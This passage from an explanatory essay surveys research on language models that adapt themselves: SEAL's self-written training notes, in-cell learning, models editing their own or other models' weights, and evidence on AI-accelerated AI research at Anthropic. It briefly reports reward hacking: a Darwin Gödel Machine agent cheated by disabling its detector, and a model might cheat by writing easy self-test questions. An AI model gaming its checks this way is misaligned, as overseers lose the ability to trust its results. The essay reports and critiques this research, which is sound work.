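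The test on company reports fits this objection. GEPA wrote general advice about financial analysis, and its predictions for later years got worse. But the researchers also found that a simple rule, reading only certain sections of each report, would have made money before the Covid pandemic. So some useful advice could have gone into a note, but GEPA did not find it.

A model with a large context doesn't necessarily use it well, either. In the Gmail tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which can take in a million tokens, completed 7 per cent of three-step chains, while DeepSeek-V3.2 completed 30 per cent with a context about an eighth as large. Flash-Lite is a small, cheap model from 2025, so stronger models may do better.

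Training on examples did help with the same tasks. An eight-billion-weight model completed no three-step chains before the researchers fine-tuned it on a stronger model's successful attempts, and 40 per cent afterwards. The comparison with ACE isn't fair, because ACE started from a larger model and had no stronger model to copy. But the result shows that training can reduce some failures, at least in small models. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* concludes that notes alone are insufficient in most of its settings, but cautions that larger models might behave differently.

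The DGM complicates the objection, because code can store some skills that would be hard to convey in advice. Its agents no longer had to remember to edit files carefully once they had a tool that replaced a piece of text only if it appeared exactly once. But someone or something has to understand a skill well enough to program it. Nobody has managed to program much of what people learn through practice, such as recognising a face or judging when a customer is about to lose patience, so engineers train networks to do these things from examples.

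## A language model that writes its own training data

Notes help an agent only while they are in its context. A model could instead train on its notes, so that their contents end up in its weights. *Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari et al., 2025) describes SEAL, a system built at MIT that does this. A small model scored 33 per cent on questions about a text without the text in its context, and 47 per cent after training on notes it had written about the text. But when the model learned several texts in a row, it gradually forgot the earlier ones.

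### From a passage to a test question

Zweiger and colleagues compare their method to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam. They call the model's notes "self-edits" because the notes determine how its weights change.

Suppose an invented encyclopedia passage says: "The Vellin bridge opened in 1931. Its engineer, Ida Morrow, built it with steel from the town's old shipyard." SEAL handles the passage in five steps:

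1. The software gives the model the passage, with a prompt to list what follows from it directly or indirectly.
2. The model writes its list. One line might be "Ida Morrow reused steel from a shipyard", and another "Vellin had a shipyard before it had this bridge".
3. A copy of the model trains on the passage and the list, using LoRA to keep the training cheap.
4. The software takes the passage away and asks the copy, "Where did the steel for the Vellin bridge come from?"
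5. A second language model, GPT-4.1, compares the copy's answer with a reference answer and marks it right or wrong.

If w stands for the current weights and n for the notes, the copy's weights are

w′ = FineTune(w, n)

and the copy's score on the questions measures how useful the notes were. This is the inner loop. O'Neill and colleagues had to supply the varied examples that helped their model remember facts, whereas SEAL's model writes its own.

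The outer loop teaches the model to write better notes. For each passage, the model writes five different lists, and each list trains three separate copies, because chance affects how well any one copy does. The software averages each list's three scores and keeps the list with the highest average. A list containing only "This passage is about a bridge" would score lower than one that included the steel and the shipyard. After 50 passages, the original model trains on the 50 winning lists as examples of good note-taking. It then starts again with new passages.

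This is a simple form of reinforcement learning. Zweiger and colleagues also tried two more elaborate forms, including GRPO, but found the training unstable. Training is difficult partly because the value of a list depends on the model that trains on it. Notes that helped an earlier version of the model may not help the current one, so the model has to write and test new ones in every round.

The software discards the copies after each test, so the original model keeps a tendency to write useful notes but not what the copies learned about the Vellin bridge. To keep those facts, someone would have to use the updated copy instead of discarding it.

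### What the notes added

For the main experiment, Zweiger and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a free model with about seven billion weights, and passages from SQuAD, a Stanford reading test based on Wikipedia. After two rounds of the outer loop, they tested the model on 200 new passages with 974 questions. In one version of the test, a separate copy of the model learned each passage, and in the other, a single copy learned all 200 in one training run. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly without the passage in the prompt, as reported in June 2025.

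| What the copy trained on | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7 | 32.7 |
| The passage | 33.5 | 32.2 |
| The passage and the model's notes, before the outer loop | 39.7 | 41.0 |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3 | 39.4 |
| The passage and the model's notes, after the outer loop | 47.0 | 43.8 |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped. Training on the model's own notes added about six points before it had practiced writing them, and practice added another seven. More than half of the answers were still wrong, although the model could easily understand these passages when they were in its context.

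Much of the publicity was about the comparison with GPT-4.1, a far larger model. On single passages SEAL led by 0.7 points, or about seven questions out of 974, which suggests the two sets of notes were equally good. The lead on 200 passages looks bigger, but SLT Creative's *Self-Adapting Language Models (SEAL)* puts SEAL's score on that test at about 58 per cent, and the figures may have changed when the MIT group revised the paper. The single-passage results are safer to rely on.

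The wording of the prompt mattered as much as the outer loop. When Zweiger and colleagues added one word to the prompt, so that it asked for a "long list" of implications, the untrained model's notes led to a score of 49.3 per cent. This was higher than SEAL's score with the original prompt after two rounds of reinforcement learning. A prompt to rewrite the passage in several ways led to 49.4 per cent. The outer loop still raised the score with every prompt, by between 2.5 and 11.4 points, and the highest score, 55.6 per cent, came from combining it with the rewriting prompt.

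### Settings for a puzzle

The second experiment used puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, had only about a billion weights and no special training on ARC.

Here the self-edit was a set of choices about training. The model chose whether to add rotated, mirrored or resized copies of the example grids, how large the training steps should be, and how many times to go through the examples. The software then trained a copy of the model with those settings and checked the copy's answer to the puzzle. In the outer loop, the model tried 15 combinations of settings on each of 11 puzzles and trained on the combinations that had produced correct answers.

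The model chose settings five times for each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 attempts (72.5 per cent) led to a correct answer. Before the outer loop, 20 per cent did. With only the examples in its context and no training, the model solved none of the puzzles. Settings that human researchers had tuned by hand solved all eight.

These numbers are a poor measure of how good the model is at ARC, because Zweiger and colleagues picked only puzzles that the hand-tuned settings could solve. Those settings were also the same for every puzzle, so a model could do well by finding one good combination of settings, without learning to match them to the puzzle. Still, the model chose training settings, which is ordinarily an engineer's job.

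### Several updates in a row

VentureBeat quotes two X users who were excited about SEAL. One said that MIT had built an AI that could rewrite its own code, which is wrong, since SEAL's model writes training text and chooses settings. The other announced "the end of the frozen-weights era", a claim that depends on whether a model can keep updating itself.

Zweiger and colleagues tested this by giving the model eight passages in sequence. After each passage, the model wrote notes and trained on them, starting from the weights the previous update had produced. They then retested it on every passage so far. Scores on earlier passages fell gradually as the updates accumulated, because each update changed weights that earlier ones had used. The model did not collapse altogether, but the test covered only eight passages.

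SEAL did nothing to prevent forgetting. It did not replay earlier passages, and the outer loop rewarded notes only for how much they helped with the current passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest penalising notes that damage earlier knowledge. Jyothish Pari, a co-author, told VentureBeat that reinforcement learning appears to cause less forgetting than ordinary fine-tuning, so a future version might use it in the inner loop too.

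The other obstacle is time. Testing one list of notes takes 30 to 45 seconds, because the software has to fine-tune a copy of the model and then question it. One round of the outer loop needs 750 such tests (50 passages, with five lists per passage and three copies of the model per list), which took about six hours on two Nvidia H100 processors. Most reinforcement learning for language models takes much less computation, since the software can score an answer without training anything. After the outer loop, learning a new passage takes only one list and one round of fine-tuning. But a company would have to do that every time the model received information worth keeping, and Pari says this would require new computing infrastructure.

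### What people still supply

In the first experiment, the model controlled only the content of its notes. Zweiger and colleagues chose the passages, wrote the prompt, set the training speed and ran the outer loop. The questions and correct answers came from SQuAD. The model had no way to detect a gap in its knowledge and search for a passage to fill it.

The need for an answer key is the most serious of these limits, because most text doesn't come with one. Zweiger and colleagues propose that the model could write its own questions while the passage is still in its context. It could then learn from any document, but it could also cheat by writing easy questions to earn a perfect score, much as the Darwin Gödel Machine's agent cheated by disabling its detector.

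In *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation*, Cheong, Cong and colleagues (2026) also let the model write the prompts. In each round, their model, Qwen3-8B, wrote five prompts for note-taking and chose training settings for each. One version, which could consult an archive of past prompts and their scores, peaked at 45.1 per cent on questions about the passages. The MIT group's best prompt reached 50.3 per cent under the same conditions. The version with the archive scored lower even though its archive started with the MIT group's prompts, including the two that scored highest.

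The model beat a mediocre human prompt, but it soon stopped exploring. Within a few rounds its prompts had become nearly alike, and the archive sometimes sped this up by repeatedly showing the model the same successes. Cheong and colleagues think a model may need a direct reward for trying something new.

### Other places to put the change

Unlike SEAL, which makes changes between tasks that are meant to last, test-time training changes a model's weights during a single task and then undoes the changes. For each ARC puzzle, the software trains the model on altered copies of the puzzle's examples, collects the answer and restores the original weights. The model would have to train again if it were given the same puzzle the next day. The hand-tuned settings in the MIT experiment came from earlier work on this method. With those settings, as noted above, the model solved all eight selected puzzles,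 compared with none without training.

Google's designs build the learning into the network itself. In Titans, a small memory network changes as the model reads, and Google reported that this helped the model find single facts in texts of more than two million tokens. What the memory learns is lost if the model starts each text with a fresh memory, and it outlasts the session only if the operator saves it. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) goes further and treats a whole model as a set of nested learning processes, each with its own flow of information. On this view, learning from the context and learning by training are the same kind of process at different levels. *Nested Learning* reports promising results for the HOPE model in absorbing new knowledge and reasoning over long texts. HOPE's slower weights could in principle carry something over from one session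 to the next.

A third approach accepts permanent changes and tries to keep them small. *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025) uses networks with memory layers, which are large banks of slots. Each input uses only a few slots. To teach the model a new text, the software updates only the slots that this text uses heavily and other texts hardly use. If one slot responds to almost every English sentence and another mainly to sentences about bridges, the passage about Vellin would change only the second. The software ranks the slots with TF-IDF, a formula that search engines use to find a document's distinctive words.

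On factual questions, this method caused less forgetting than LoRA or fine-tuning the whole model for the same amount of learning. It changes the model's weights, so the changes last. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to models that were built without them, and again finds quick learning with little forgetting. Fine-tuning the whole model taught it less and made it much worse at GSM8K, a test of school arithmetic. Both papers tested only factual knowledge, which a model can also look up. The 2025 paper acknowledges this and presents facts as a first step towards broader learning.

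### An update inside the rounding error

*In-Cell Learning* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) claims that a model can keep learning while the file its developer released stays the same. The way developers compress models explains how both could be true.

To save space, a developer can round each weight to one of 16 values. Suppose the permitted values near some weight are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The file then stores 0.2 for anything between 0.15 and 0.25. Liu and colleagues call that interval a cell, and they let training move the weight within it. Moving the weight from 0.20 to 0.23 affects the model's answers, but rounding it again gives 0.2, the same value as in the released file.

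To guarantee that no weight leaves its cell, they calculate each one as

weight = ŵ + M · tanh(u)

Here ŵ is the value in the file, M is a fixed distance that fits inside the cell, and u is a number that training can adjust. The value of tanh is always between −1 and 1, so if ŵ is 0.2 and M is 0.04, the weight stays between 0.16 and 0.24 however long training goes on.

The update is stored in a second file, so the released file stays unchanged, and the model uses both to answer questions. Removing the second file restores the original model exactly, which is useful to a hospital or a bank that has approved a particular version. But the updated model is a different model, and Liu and colleagues say that the original's test results do not carry over to it. An assistant like the imaginary CodeBot could still drift, but its owners could more easily restore the original.

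Ordinary LoRA can also leave the original file unchanged, but in-cell learning limits how far each weight can move. Liu and colleagues compared the two in 16 training runs that went normally, and confining the update to the cells reduced the damage to the model's general command of language in every run.

The cells can hold many facts. The method taught compressed versions of Qwen3 and Gemma, two families of free models, 83 to 99 per cent of a collection of real facts. Liu and colleagues had checked that six of the models didn't know the facts beforehand, but did not check the three largest. The models could also combine two new facts that had never appeared together in the training text, so they had learned more than the wording.

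Facts were harder to retain over a sequence of updates. After five later updates, a model retained 19 per cent of the first batch of facts, or 85 per cent if it also replayed samples of the earlier material. Even with replay, it recalled only 31 per cent of 3,000 facts learned in batches, compared with 61 per cent when it trained on all of them together. Each update also uses up some of the room in the cells. When little is left, the operator has to round the updated weights into a new file, which changed as many as a third of the stored values in some runs. The released file therefore stays the same for a limited number of updates before a new release replaces it.

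In the longest test, an eight-billion-weight model was given six batches in a row, with replay and a new file after every second batch. In two runs, it kept at least 93 per cent of what it had first learned from each earlier batch, but it became worse at learning new ones. In the first run it learned 76 per cent of the first batch and only 38 per cent of the last, and the second run was similar. This resembles the loss of plasticity that Dohare and colleagues found. The sequence also had side effects, including a 13.7-point fall on HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

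The evidence for the central guarantee is strong. The guarantee follows from the formula, and Liu and colleagues checked it on billions of weights. In two long sequences without a new file, one weight out of 1.4 billion ended up outside its cell. The evidence that a model can go on learning this way is weaker. It comes from a single team's technical report. The team mostly tested small models, ran the longest test twice, and ran the comparison on the largest model once. It has published its code and result files, so others can check the work. The team also reports that models learned to recognise the right parameter names for an unfamiliar programming library, but leaves open whether they could use the library to write working programs.

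The report's subtitle, "Language Models That Update Their Own Weights", overstates what the models do. An operator supplies the documents, starts the training and decides when to issue a new file. Liu and colleagues mention self-directed updates only as a future possibility. SEAL's model has more influence over its own training because it writes the notes.

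## A language model that edits its own weights

SEAL and in-cell learning both change a model's weights through training. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (Fan, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to change them without training. A free model with 27 billion weights examined its own weights and wrote a short program that changed some of them. Its score on unseen mathematics problems rose from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, almost entirely because it finished more answers before reaching a length limit. No edit has yet built on an earlier one.

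The paper opens with Turing's 1947 remark about machines that alter their own instructions, but ends the quotation before his warning that this alone would not get very far.

### When a stronger model edits a smaller one

On 2 November 2026, about two weeks before the paper appeared, Rikiya Takehi and colleagues at MIT published a blog post on what they called weight-space programming, in which a language model directly reads or changes another network's weights. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra access to the roughly 0.8 billion weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a free model. On mathematics problems, the small model often repeated the same text until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens without answering.

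According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *MIT 研究者提出「权重空间编程」*, Astra traced the repetition to two layers of the network and weakened it by changing 131,072 weights, or 0.016 per cent of the total. The share of answers that hit the limit fell from 93 to 33.1 per cent. The model's score rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent on the MATH-500 problem set and from 21.0 to 62.3 on a test of following instructions.

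The MIT group also tried the method on Gemma 3 270M, an even smaller model that rarely got stuck in this way. Its MATH-500 score rose from 6.8 per cent to at most 7.7 per cent. The group concluded that editing weights can remove an obstacle to using abilities a model already has, but might not create abilities it lacks.

Other researchers soon tested these claims. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) reports a replication with another company's model, Claude Opus 5.5, using repeated attempts and marking rules fixed in advance. It also controls for temperature, which sets how randomly a model picks its next word, because changing the temperature might break a loop without any repair. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026) reports that leading models can turn a program into weights and can read a network's input layer, which is much less than understanding the whole network.

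*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* (2026) is more sceptical. It found that the model it tested read weights mostly through simple arithmetic on nearby numbers and prior expectations, without tracing how information flows through the network. It also notes that the prompt stated what each input stood for when Astra identified which game a network had been trained to play. An edit that raises a test score may therefore come from trial and error, though the paper leaves open whether that happened at MIT. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI models can tinker with one another’s brains* that Astra could probably do this only because its training had included earlier experiments by people.

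### What happens in a session

In the MIT work, the editor was thousands of times larger than the models it edited. Fan and colleagues instead had each model edit its own weights. They used four of Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 4, 9 and 27 billion weights, and gave each a few hours to improve itself at competition mathematics.

Before the session, the model answers 256 practice problems. It then receives its graded answers, with a summary of how many were right and how many ran out of tokens. At each turn it can take one of three actions:

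- It can run Python code that reads its weights and writes new values.
- It can ask for its hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer of the network passes to the next.
- It can ask for a paired test, in which the original and edited versions answer the same practice problems with the same random seeds.

The software blocks gradients, the calculations ordinary training uses to determine which way to move each weight. It also rejects edits that only multiply a whole block of weights by one number, because that could act like a change of temperature. The model can run itself up to 20 times for tests and readings. At the end, it submits or withdraws its edit.

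In one session, the 27-billion-weight model had run out of tokens on 80.5 per cent of its practice answers, but 96 per cent of those it finished were right. The model wrote that its reasoning was "sound" but "too verbose". It compared its hidden states on finished and unfinished answers, then edited two late layers where they differed most. The edit did badly in tests, correcting one answer and spoiling six in one of them. The model then guessed that the problem might begin earlier in the network and made a small change to layer 8. This change improved results in all three tests, by 14 answers to 4 in the last, and the model submitted it.

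The model that runs the session keeps its original weights. Its edits apply only to the version it tests, so it doesn't become a better editor as the session goes on.

### How the layer-8 edit works

The edit replaces a grid of weights, W, with

W − αuuᵀW

W converts a layer's internal numbers into the list of numbers that the layer adds to the hidden state. The direction u is a list of numbers scaled to a length of 1, and α is the fraction of W's output along u that the edit removes.

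Real hidden states contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose the average hidden state is (2, 1) for finished answers and (5, 5) for unfinished ones. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives u = (0.6, 0.8), the direction that separates unfinished answers from finished ones.

Now suppose the layer would add (10, 5) to the hidden state. The amount of this that points along u is

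0.6 × 10 + 0.8 × 5 = 10.

The model chose an α of 0.05, so the edit removes 5 per cent of that amount, which is 0.5. It subtracts 0.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.3, 0.4), and the layer now adds (9.7, 4.6). The amount along u has fallen from 10 to 9.5. The amount at right angles to u, along (0.8, −0.6), is still 5, so the edit has changed only the amount along u.

Because the change is in W, it applies to every later question and needs no further computation. Researchers already used this technique to change models, and the software included a function for it. The model chose the layer, the answers to compare and the strength of the edit. On 490 unseen problems, the edit raised the score from 57.2 to 58.3 per cent, which was barely statistically significant.

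### Eight attempts from the same starting point

The larger gain comes from a later series of eight sessions in which Fan and colleagues added an outside check. They set aside 300 practice problems that the model could not see. Before the model submitted an edit, the software tested the edit on 256 of these, and the model could still withdraw it. The model could also test up to four edits side by side.

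Several of the resulting edits changed the model's linear-attention layers, which keep a running summary of the text. The layers' decay rate and "time-step bias" affect how quickly older material fades from that summary. Changes in the table are in percentage points.

| Session | Edit | Outside check | Decision | Change on 490 unseen problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Raised the time-step bias by 3.0 in seven layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +0.5, could be chance |
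| 2 | Subtracted five times the amount along one direction in layer 63 | +6.6 | Submitted | +4.0 |
| 3, 4 and 7 | None kept | None | Withdrawn | None |
| 5 | Changed the decay rate in one layer | +0.2 | Withdrawn | Not tested |
| 6 | Changed the decay rate in nine layers | +0.2 | Withdrawn | Not tested |
| 8 | Raised the time-step bias by 0.5 in all 48 linear-attention layers | +2.5 | Submitted | +6.6 |

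Session 2's edit used the same formula with an α of 5, which would change the amount along u from 10 to −40 in the two-number example. The edit therefore reversed the signal and made it four times as strong, a much cruder change than the one in layer 8.

Each edited version answered each of the 490 problems eight times. Session 8 gained 6.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5.0 to 8.1, so the gain is very unlikely to be luck. The true gain may be a little smaller, because session 8 was the best of several attempts and the best result is usually an overestimate.

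The appendix mentions more sessions. Two, run under an earlier version of these rules, produced no edit. Before that, the 27-billion-weight model had withdrawn its edit in one session, submitted the layer-8 edit in another, and started a third that the researchers stopped because its tests were too slow. In all, twelve of the model's sessions ran to the end, and three of those produced a significant improvement.

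The outside check helped, since the model had kept the edits in sessions 5 and 6 until the check showed almost no benefit. But the check gave the same score, 2.5 points, to the weakest submitted edit and the best one. It also limited answers to 4,096 tokens, while the final test allowed 16,384.

In Fan and colleagues' experiment, all eight sessions began with the original weights and differed only in their random seeds, so the model in session 8 had no access to the edit from session 2 or to anything it had learned while making it. Fan and colleagues therefore misdescribe the experiment when they write in their abstract that the model "keeps getting better", with "each edit improving on the last". Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a Chinese overview of self-improving AI, also misdescribes it, as eight rounds of improvement in a row.

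The paper's claim that accuracy "only rises" depends on a rule that each submitted edit replaces the previous one. The three submitted edits gained 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, in that order, but three unequal results in random order would rise like this one time in six. If session 8 had come first, the rule would have replaced its edit with a worse one. A developer relying on the outside check would have kept session 2's edit, which scored 6.6 on the check, and discarded the better one from session 8.

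### Finishing more answers

An answer counted as wrong if the model was still reasoning when it reached the limit. The final scores therefore depend on how many answers the model finished and how many of those were right. The last row below follows from the two above it.

| | Original model | Session 2 | Session 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ran out of tokens | 33.6% | 28.8% | 26.1% |
| Correct, out of all answers | 57.2% | 61.3% | 63.8% |
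| Correct, out of finished answers | 86.1% | 86.1% | 86.3% |

Session 8's edit let the model finish 7.5 more answers in every hundred. If it got those right at its old rate of 86.1 per cent, its score would rise by about 6.5 points, nearly the whole gain. The extra answers may have been to harder problems, so these averages could miss some changes in reasoning, but they are no evidence that the model reasons better when it finishes.

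The gain is still useful, because a model that solves a problem but never gives its answer gets no credit. On one problem, the original model repeated the same sentence 549 times until it reached the limit, while the version edited in session 8 answered correctly.

However, only 5.6 per cent of the original model's answers ended in such a loop, while 33.6 per cent ran out of tokens. Many of the other unfinished answers were simply long, and a higher token limit might also have let some of them finish. That would require more computation for every long answer, whereas the edit adds none after the session.

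If more repairs of this kind stopped the model from ever running out of tokens, and it did as well on the newly finished answers as on the rest, it would still score only about 86 per cent. To score higher, it would have to solve problems it now gets wrong.

### Smaller versions of the same model

The token limit also cut off many of the smaller models' answers, but none of these models repaired the fault. The 2-billion-weight model wrote that it was "a text model without actual neural network weights" to edit. Nine in ten pieces of code it wrote failed, and it made no edit.

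The 4-billion-weight model added random noise to its weights. In each of its 17 paired tests, the original version solved 40 to 50 per cent of the problems and the edited version solved none. The model kept adding changes anyway, but withdrew them all at the end. The 9-billion-weight model tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not show any harm. It submitted an edit that reduced its score on unseen problems from 47.5 per cent to zero.

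Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability "emerges with scale". The evidence is thin, because each of the smaller models had only one complete session on its own weights, while the largest had twelve. The conditions also differed. All the smaller models worked with the limit of 16,384 tokens, and the largest model withdrew its edit in its one complete session at that limit. Every improvement came from sessions with the shorter limit, which made tests faster. The largest model did respond better to evidence in all its reported sessions, usually by dropping an edit when a test showed that it did harm.

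### Repairing a damaged copy

A failed session could mean that the model is a poor editor or that its weights contain no simple fault to fix. To tell these explanations apart, Fan and colleagues created a fault themselves. In a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, they overwrote eight rows of weights in layer 30 with random numbers 200 times as large as usual. The copy could no longer solve any of 200 test problems. The undamaged model then had a session on the copy. It had been told that some values were corrupt, but not which ones.

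After several wrong guesses, the model compared the largest weight in each of many grids with that grid's typical weight. The ratio was 1,397 for one grid in layer 30 and no higher than 162 for any other. The model then wrote a rule that reduced any weight above 15 times the typical size to that limit. It applied the rule to the damaged grid and to 19 others that didn't need it.

The repaired copy solved 33.0 per cent of the problems, compared with 58.5 per cent for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied the rule to the damaged grid alone, the score was 55.0 per cent. The model had therefore found the right cause, but its changes to the other grids undid much of the benefit.

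The repair also restored most of the model's accuracy on image problems, although the model had tested it only on written mathematics. On six sets of these problems, the damaged copy scored 7.3 per cent, the repaired copy 70.2 and the undamaged model 84.3. In a test of clicking the right part of a screen, the repair raised the score from 0 to 89 out of 100.

Removing the noise helped with both mathematics and image problems because both used the damaged layer, not because the model had learned anything about images from mathematics. The repair did not recover the lost weights. The new values in the damaged rows were still random, but they were far smaller, and the copy worked because they no longer overwhelmed everything else.

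An undamaged model repaired a damaged copy of itself, whereas Fan and colleagues compare it to a broken robot that fixes itself. The fault was also unusually easy to detect once the model made the right comparison. Random numbers 20 or 60 times the usual size left the copy about as accurate as before, so the researchers used the strength that broke it. Even so, none of the smaller models found the fault in their own damaged copies. The 9-billion-weight model once printed figures in which the damaged grid stood out by a factor of eight, but it did not act on them.

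In these sessions, the software did not stop the model from opening the original weights on disk. The researchers checked all 573 pieces of code from this and the other early sessions and found that none opened them.

### Can the gains build up?

If premise 1 means that a model can never usefully change its own weights, this experiment refutes it. The change lasts until someone removes it, and it helped on problems the model had not seen. Unlike SEAL's model, this one also decided which weights to change and by how much.

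People still set the goal, supplied problems with known answers, built the tools and ran the checks. Each session began with a summary showing that many answers were running out of tokens, and the instructions were to fix that problem. A model in practical use would often have neither an answer key nor a summary of its mistakes.

To find out whether such gains build up, researchers would have to run several sessions in a row, each starting with the model edited in the previous one. Fan and colleagues leave this for future work. It would be a small test of recursive self-improvement, though an edit that only helps the model finish its answers might do little for its skill at editing. The edits might also interfere with each other. Sessions 2 and 8 both targeted unfinished answers, so combining their edits could gain less than the sum of their separate gains (4.0 and 6.6 points), or make the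 model worse.

Adding new knowledge is probably harder. The best edit added one number, 0.5, to a set of existing weights, and the layer-8 edit weakened an existing signal. To store the melting point of an unfamiliar metal this way, a model would have to work out which of its billions of weights to change, and to what values, so that the fact and nothing else came up when needed. Neither Fan and colleagues nor the MIT group showed a language model doing this, and the small gain on Gemma suggests that direct editing does little when there is no obstacle to remove.

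Everything known about self-editing comes from one team working with one family of models. The Rio Times looked for an independent replication on 26 November 2026 and found none. The replications of weight-space programming are of the earlier MIT work, in which one model edits another.

The effect on other skills is also unknown. The models that edited their own undamaged weights answered only mathematics problems, and the image tests used the repaired copy. Session 8's edit changed how quickly all 48 linear-attention layers lose older material, which could plausibly make the model worse at remembering the start of a long document. Fan and colleagues say that people should evaluate every self-edited model for safety as well as for the task, and approve it before use, but they did not evaluate safety themselves.

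## AI systems that help build their successors

In the self-editing experiment, every session started from the original weights, so the gains didn't accumulate. Anthropic carries gains from one release to the next by using what it learned from building one frozen version of its model Claude to build the next. Claude now does a growing share of this work. In November 2026, METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, mostly because of AI. It is less clear whether the process can sustain itself, and Anthropic has kept most of the evidence secret.

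### Good's argument

In 1965, Irving John Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing, defined an "ultraintelligent" machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good had no doubt that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. Salvaggio (2026) quotes this passage in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*.

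No individual machine has to change for this to happen. A frozen model could design a better model, which could also stay frozen while it designed the next. So machines could still overtake people even if Premise 1 were true of every machine ever built.

The argument has a gap, because "better" can mean only slightly better. Suppose a machine that scores 100 on some scale designs one that scores 110, which designs one that scores 115, and so on, with each gain half the one before. Every machine is better than its designer, but none reaches 120.

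Good's argument also starts with a machine that outperforms every person at every intellectual task. No such machine exists, so the practical question is whether the process can start earlier, with models that do only part of the research.

### When the process speeds up

Two numbers determine the answer. Divide progress into steps of equal size, such as ten points on a test of ability. Suppose each step is d times as hard as the one before, because researchers tend to find the easy improvements first. Suppose each step also makes research s times as fast, because the better model can do more of the work. Then

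time for the next step = (d/s) × time for this step.

Progress speeds up only if s is greater than d. The table shows one case where s is greater than d and one where it is smaller. In both cases, the first step takes 12 months.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d = 1.5, s = 2 | 12 months | 9 | 6.8 | 5.1 | 3.8 |
| d = 2, s = 1.5 | 12 months | 16 | 21.3 | 28.4 | 37.9 |

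In the top row, each step takes three-quarters as long as the last. This can't continue forever, because infinitely many improvements would then fit into 48 months. Training a large model takes time however clever its designer is, so at some point s would have to fall or d would have to rise. The formula shows when progress speeds up, but not how far it goes.

In the bottom row, AI speeds up research at every step, but progress still slows down. The second step takes 16 months instead of the 24 it would have taken without AI, but the difficulty grows faster than AI can offset it. Evidence that AI speeds up research therefore doesn't show that the process sustains itself.

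Successive improvements do get harder in practice. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. The chip industry kept up by hiring more researchers, whereas in Good's scenario the machines themselves would do the extra research.

Forethought, a research organisation, argues that AI could find better training methods, network designs and scaffolds for existing chips, and calls the possible result a software intelligence explosion. It is responding to sceptics, who often point out that AI systems can't build better chips quickly. In a July 2026 note, two researchers at METR describe *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper they wrote with seven other economists. The paper uses simple models of how AI may speed up AI research to study whether the rapid progress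 of the past five years is likely to accelerate. The models can't answer this without measurements of d and s, which few people outside the AI companies have been able to make.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR had closer access to Anthropic than most outsiders. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October 2026 and held about fifteen interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it could see, which included test scores for unreleased models, measures of training efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys.

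On 5 November METR published the results as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The report's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single number. Mowshowitz quotes the central finding that since October 2025 the index had grown at 1.9 times its earlier rate, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At 1.9 times the earlier rate, an index that used to rise by 10 points a year would rise by about 19.

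Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It was less sure of this than the confidence interval might suggest, and would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of doing the analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that an analysis of models from all developers gave 1.4. METR suggested that this last figure might be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would make its recent growth look faster than it was, or because its models are less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

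Much of the evidence comes from unreleased models, which outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at the released models could see a single jump, with a model called Mythos, and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. The faster trend becomes clear only when the unreleased models are included. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three recent unreleased models, Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, which finished training between July and October 2026.

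METR's conclusion covers only "well-specified" tasks, where it is clear what counts as success, such as repairing a program until it passes its tests. It does not cover tasks like choosing which research idea deserves six months' work. The index also has no natural unit, so nobody knows whether a rise from 150 to 160 is as large an improvement as a rise from 140 to 150. On a different scale, the same models could show more or less acceleration.

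Even if the figure of 1.9 is right, we can't infer from it whether s is greater than d. At that rate, progress that used to take a year now takes about 6.3 months. If the next equal amount takes about three months, the process is speeding itself up, but if it takes another 6.3, AI has given Anthropic a single large boost. METR found evidence that some growth rates had recently risen further, according to the summary of its report that uncutnews.ch reprinted in German. But a twelve-month average can't distinguish these possibilities well, and the tests in the index are becoming too easy for the newest models.

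### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

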